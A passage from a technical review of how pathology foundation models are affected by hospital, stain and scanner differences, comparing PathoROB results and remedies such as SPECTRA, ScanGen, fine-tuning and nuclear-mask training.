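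DINOv2-B, which was never trained on tissue, had a higher index on Camelyon than 12 of the 20 pathology models. Training on tissue can therefore strengthen the hospital's influence on a model's features, as the earlier comparison of KimiaNet with DenseNet suggested. But DINOv2-B was also the worst at recognising tumours, and it ranked near the bottom on PathoROB's TCGA patches.

Hibou-L and CONCH ranked in the opposite order in the experiments of Şirin and colleagues, where Hibou-L kept its accuracy without low frequencies (average colour and broad shading) and CONCH lost much of its accuracy. The two studies used different tissue, but the contrast suggests that relying little on low frequencies doesn't make a model robust to differences between hospitals.

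### Does the margin predict shortcut learning?

PathoROB also tests directly for shortcut learning. Researchers freeze a model and train a linear classifier on its features, using training sets in which hospital and diagnosis are linked to different degrees. Cramér's V measures the strength of the link, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). With two hospitals and two diagnoses, V equals the absolute value of the phi coefficient that Bender and colleagues used. The number of patches from each hospital and of each class stays the same across the training sets, and hospital and diagnosis are not linked in the test sets.

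Grisi and colleagues ran this test on their 20 models and measured the loss at each V as

g(V) = (a(V) − a(0)) / (a(0) − chance),

where a is balanced accuracy. A fall from 0.95 to 0.792 removes 35% of the accuracy above chance, while a fall from 0.60 to 0.50 removes all of it. PathoROB's original measure, the percentage drop in accuracy, treats these two cases as equal.

Models with higher median margins lost less accuracy. On test patches from the training hospitals, the rank correlation was 0.88 for Camelyon and 0.93 for each of the other two collections. On patches from new hospitals, it was 0.64 for Camelyon and 0.85 and 0.77 for the other two. A weaker correlation is unsurprising there, because accuracy also depends on how well the classifier generalizes to unfamiliar slides.

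Hermann and colleagues' idea of availability may explain the relationship. If a model's features vary more between hospitals than between tissues, a linear classifier can pick up the hospital more easily, so a weaker correlation between hospital and label is enough to make it use the hospital as a cue.

The margin isn't clearly better than the index at predicting these losses. The index had correlations of 0.86 to 0.92 on the training hospitals, and on new hospitals it did about as well or slightly better. On Camelyon, ranking the models by how often a patch's neighbours reveal its hospital gives almost the same order as ranking them by the margin (a correlation of −0.94). The margin's main advantage is that it can show which patches are at risk.

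Grisi and colleagues also tested four models that summarise whole slides, using 1,000 prostate biopsies from two centres. Only PRISM had a positive median margin. MOOZY's median was slightly negative, but it lost the least accuracy on the training hospitals (6.5%, against 7.8% for PRISM and 24.5% for Prov-GigaPath). MOOZY's pretraining data included the collection these biopsies came from, which may have helped it.

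### Larger models are not reliably more robust

BIFOLD reports that larger models trained on more diverse data and models that combine images and text did best. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) tested 12 pathology models under 11 kinds of image change. All 12 were more robust than ordinary networks, but medium-sized ones such as UNI2 and Virchow2 matched or beat larger ones. On Camelyon, CONCH did much better than Hibou-L despite being trained on about a fiftieth as many slides.

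The model in *HERO* (Li, Amidi and colleagues, 2026) scored 0.892 on PathoROB, compared with 0.861 for Virchow2, after training on 575,000 slides rather than Virchow2's 3.1 million. Its pretraining combined random cropping, colour jitter, grayscale conversion, blur and stain jitter. It also limited how many patches of each common tissue pattern the network received, so we can't tell from the score how much the augmentations contributed.

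HERO still responded to stain. A search for the same piece of tissue found the correct patch among the top ten results 79% of the time when the slide came from another scanner, but only 42% of the time when it had another stain.

### Adding a few slides with different stains

The easiest remedy is to change the final classifier's training data and leave the foundation model as it is. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tested seven AI models on soft-tissue tumours in controlled staining and scanning experiments. UNI-v2, Virchow and TITAN were encouragingly robust, particularly when the training data included a few slides with varied stains. This is compatible with the PathoROB results, because a classifier can learn not to use hospital traces when they don't help predict the labels in its training data.

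A developer can also correct a frozen model's features. BIFOLD says such corrections substantially reduce, but do not eliminate, the risk of hospital-related errors.

Other methods change the pretrained model. Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, added a small set of trainable weights and trained them with strong simulated augmentation. The adapted models showed fewer signs of dataset-specific information. But simulated augmentation can only cover differences that a developer can anticipate and imitate. Scans of the same tissue from two real scanners include all the differences the scanners introduce, such as those in sharpness, noise and compression.

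### SPECTRA

*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (November 2026) presents SPECTRA, which trains on such real pairs from PLISM, a public dataset made from thin slices of one block containing 46 types of human tissue. A laboratory stained the slices with 13 versions of H and E and scanned each on seven scanners, producing 91 slide images. Software then aligned the images, so each of 16,278 locations has a patch in all 91.

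The researchers kept three stains and two scanners out of training. For each training step, they chose two of the remaining 50 combinations of stain and scanner and took patches from the same 900 locations in both. The network had to match each patch with its counterpart among the 900 patches from the other combination. The loss has the same form as SimCLR's, except that it includes some optional weights and sums over only those 900 patches.

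All 900 candidate patches have the same combination of stain and scanner, and the patch being matched has a different one, so the network cannot use colour as a shortcut and has to match the tissue.

SPECTRA freezes each model's original weights and trains adapters, small additions amounting to 2.7–4.4% of the model's size. The researchers kept versions trained for only 100 to 200 steps, or 180,000 to 360,000 patches.

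The PathoROB index rose for all seven models, by between 0.048 and 0.366. The last two columns show how often the adapted model picked the correct location out of 256, using combinations of stain and scanner that it had not trained on:

| Model | Index before | Index after | Correct match, other scanner | Correct match, other stain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.470 | 0.836 | 99.5% | 89.7% |
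| OpenMidnight 1.1 | 0.600 | 0.888 | 99.5% | 91.2% |
| UNI2-h | 0.757 | 0.907 | 99.7% | 91.3% |
| Midnight-12k | 0.759 | 0.908 | 99.1% | 88.3% |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.800 | 0.906 | 99.5% | 91.5% |
| Virchow | 0.815 | 0.890 | 99.7% | 93.1% |
| Virchow2 | 0.861 | 0.909 | 99.1% | 90.3% |

Before the training, the models found the correct location 75–98% of the time across scanners and 56–83% across stains. Stain changes remained harder than scanner changes, but some of the remaining errors may come from differences in the tissue. The scanners all photographed the same slice, whereas different stains require neighbouring slices, which don't contain exactly the same cells. The test also used locations that the models had trained on under other conditions.

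The researchers used PathoROB to decide when to stop training, so its scores are somewhat too favourable. This bias is probably small compared with the gains. In separate 750-step runs with different batches, Phikon-v2's index was still between 0.80 and 0.82, compared with 0.47 originally.

Average performance also improved on tests that were not used to choose the versions. Across 38 slide classification tasks, each model's mean AUROC rose by 0.009 to 0.038. The average correlation between predicted and measured gene activity rose by 0.002 to 0.017. These gains are much smaller than those in the index.

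SPECTRA's experiments don't include a version trained on simulated stains, so they can't show how much the real pairs add. All the training tissue also came from one institution.

### What SPECTRA made worse

On TCGA-uniform, a test with 32 categories of TCGA patches, accuracy fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5 points in those 20. The researchers say that the models may have stopped using hospital traces or may have lost useful biological information, and that they can't tell which from their experiments. Either is plausible, since recognising a TCGA site can reveal the cancer type.

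The results for tumour grade suggest that some biological information was lost. The AUROC for grade fell in all seven models for squamous lung cancer, by 0.016 to 0.085, and in five for head and neck cancer. Grade prediction was among the least affected when Howard and colleagues kept training and test hospitals separate. However, grading can also differ between hospitals, so losing a shortcut could also have contributed to these drops.

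Calibration, which is how well predicted probabilities match actual frequencies, worsened on average for four of the seven models. The largest change was on a set of breast images, where UNI2-h's calibration error rose from 8.4 to 23.4 points, though this figure is imprecise because the set has only 132 test images. A developer who replaces a model with its adapted version should therefore recheck any threshold for a positive result.

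### ScanGen

Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, had already used matched scans, but for a single task: predicting mutations in the gene EGFR from lung cancer slides. They scanned 323 specimens on six scanners. Their method, ScanGen, keeps the foundation model frozen and trains a small network on top of it, using 54 of the specimens. It adds the loss

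L = (1 − α) d(same specimen, different scanners)² + α max(0, r − d(different specimens, same scanner))²,

where d is the distance between two sets of features. The first term pulls scans of one specimen together. The second pushes different specimens from one scanner apart until they are at least r away from each other. Without it, the network could minimise the loss by giving every slide the same features.

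The researchers measured disagreement by dividing the standard deviation of a specimen's scores across the scanners by the size of their average. On 224 test specimens:

| Model | Disagreement before | Disagreement after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon | 0.389 | 0.121 | 0.738 | 0.768 |
| UNI | 0.401 | 0.318 | 0.733 | 0.744 |
| Virchow | 0.443 | 0.206 | 0.744 | 0.758 |
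| Prov-GigaPath | 0.450 | 0.414 | 0.736 | 0.770 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.324 | 0.215 | 0.821 | 0.835 |

Disagreement fell by 8–69%, and AUROC rose slightly in every case. However, Prov-GigaPath's predictions became 11% less consistent between magnifications, and AUROC fell from 0.834 to 0.828 with one of the four tested ways of combining patches.

A weakness of the disagreement measure is that it divides by the average score, which is a logit (log odds) and can be close to zero. A standard deviation of 0.2 gives a disagreement of 0.4 if the average is 0.5, but only 0.1 if the average is 2. ScanGen could therefore have lowered the measure partly by making predictions more extreme. The share of specimens whose diagnosis changed from one scanner to another would be easier to interpret.

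Training with three types of scanner reduced disagreement across all six by 27%, and the benefit levelled off at five. The most common pair in the least successful combinations was two similar Leica scanners. A laboratory with few scanners would therefore do better to choose different makes.

### Fine-tuning ten models

In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ten models and raised the average PathoROB index from 0.72 to 0.87, a gain similar to SPECTRA's. UNI2-h, H-optimus-0, Virchow2 and Midnight-12k all ended between 0.90 and 0.93, close to their scores with SPECTRA. Among the models that had started near zero on the lymph node patches, Phikon had the smallest absolute gain, reaching 0.24, while Phikon-v2 reached 0.70.

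Before fine-tuning, Phikon-v2's features fell into clusters that partly matched the five Camelyon hospitals and had no relation to whether a patch contained tumour. After fine-tuning, they largely matched tumour and normal tissue. The fine-tuning used no images from these hospitals.

The 43% performance gain that Filiot and colleagues report is in a score based on the models' ranks, and the underlying gains are smaller. For example, the average correlation for gene activity rose from 0.398 to 0.411, and the average score on 63 slide tasks rose from 54.9 to 56.6. Filiot and colleagues also report no trade-off, but H0-mini became slightly worse on a collection of patch-level tests, and GenBio-PathFM lost 0.002 on gene activity.

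The SPECTRA paper points out that Filiot and colleagues don't disclose their training objective or data. Others can test the two adapted models the team released, but can't repeat the procedure or tell which part of it produced the gains.

Both studies measured robustness with the index and did not run PathoROB's test in which hospitals and diagnoses are linked. Grisi and colleagues found that models with a higher index lose less accuracy in that test, but they compared models pretrained by different groups. Fine-tuning could rearrange a patch's neighbours and still leave enough hospital information for a linear classifier to use. Running the linked test on each model before and after fine-tuning would show whether this happens.

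### Training with nuclear masks

Developers can also steer a network towards a feature they expect to be reliable everywhere. In *Are nuclear masks all you need for improved out-of-domain generalisation?* (NeurIPS 2024), Tomar, Binder and Kleppe chose the shape and arrangement of nuclei. They used a ResNet-50 pretrained on everyday photographs, not a pathology foundation model.

Another network first outlines the nuclei in each training patch and produces a mask, a black-and-white image that shows only where they are. The classifier then trains on the patch and the mask together, with the loss

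L = λ‖z − z′‖² + BCE(y, ŷ) + BCE(y, ŷ′).

The last two terms are the usual cross-entropy losses for the patch and the mask, which have the same label y. The first term penalises differences between the patch's features z and the mask's features z′. A mask has no stain colour or scanner noise, so features that respond to these increase the penalty. Half the time during training, the software also blacks out everything in the patch except the nuclei, which makes the two sets of features easier to match. After training, the classifier needs only the ordinary patch.

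Tomar and colleagues trained on one Camelyon17 hospital at a time and tested on the other four. These are the average accuracies:

| Training method | Without colour jitter and blur | With colour jitter and blur |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.4% | 85.5% |
| L2D (a network that generates varied images) | 77.8% | 89.1% |
| Nuclear masks | 89.2% | 91.8% |

Masks alone did better than colour jitter and blur alone, and combining them worked best. The gain was largest for the training hospital where ordinary training with colour jitter was weakest, with accuracy rising from 74.8% to 90.4%. For another hospital, accuracy fell from 93.1% to 91.8%. Adding the masks only as extra training images did not help (84.5% accuracy), and the benefit came from blacking out the background and matching the features.

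The method roughly doubled training time, from 2.5–11 hours to 5–20 hours. It had the highest average over six organs but did worse than L2D on endometrial and kidney tumours. All methods lost 12–14% on primary breast tumours, perhaps because healthy breast tissue contains epithelial cells, whereas such cells in a lymph node are almost always cancer.

These networks, like those in the other experiments with a single training hospital, had no link between hospital and label to exploit. The masks could also carry traces of the hospital, for instance if the outlining network misses more nuclei on pale slides. The method suits only diagnoses that depend on nuclei, and would discourage a network from using the mucus in mucinous colorectal cancer, for example.
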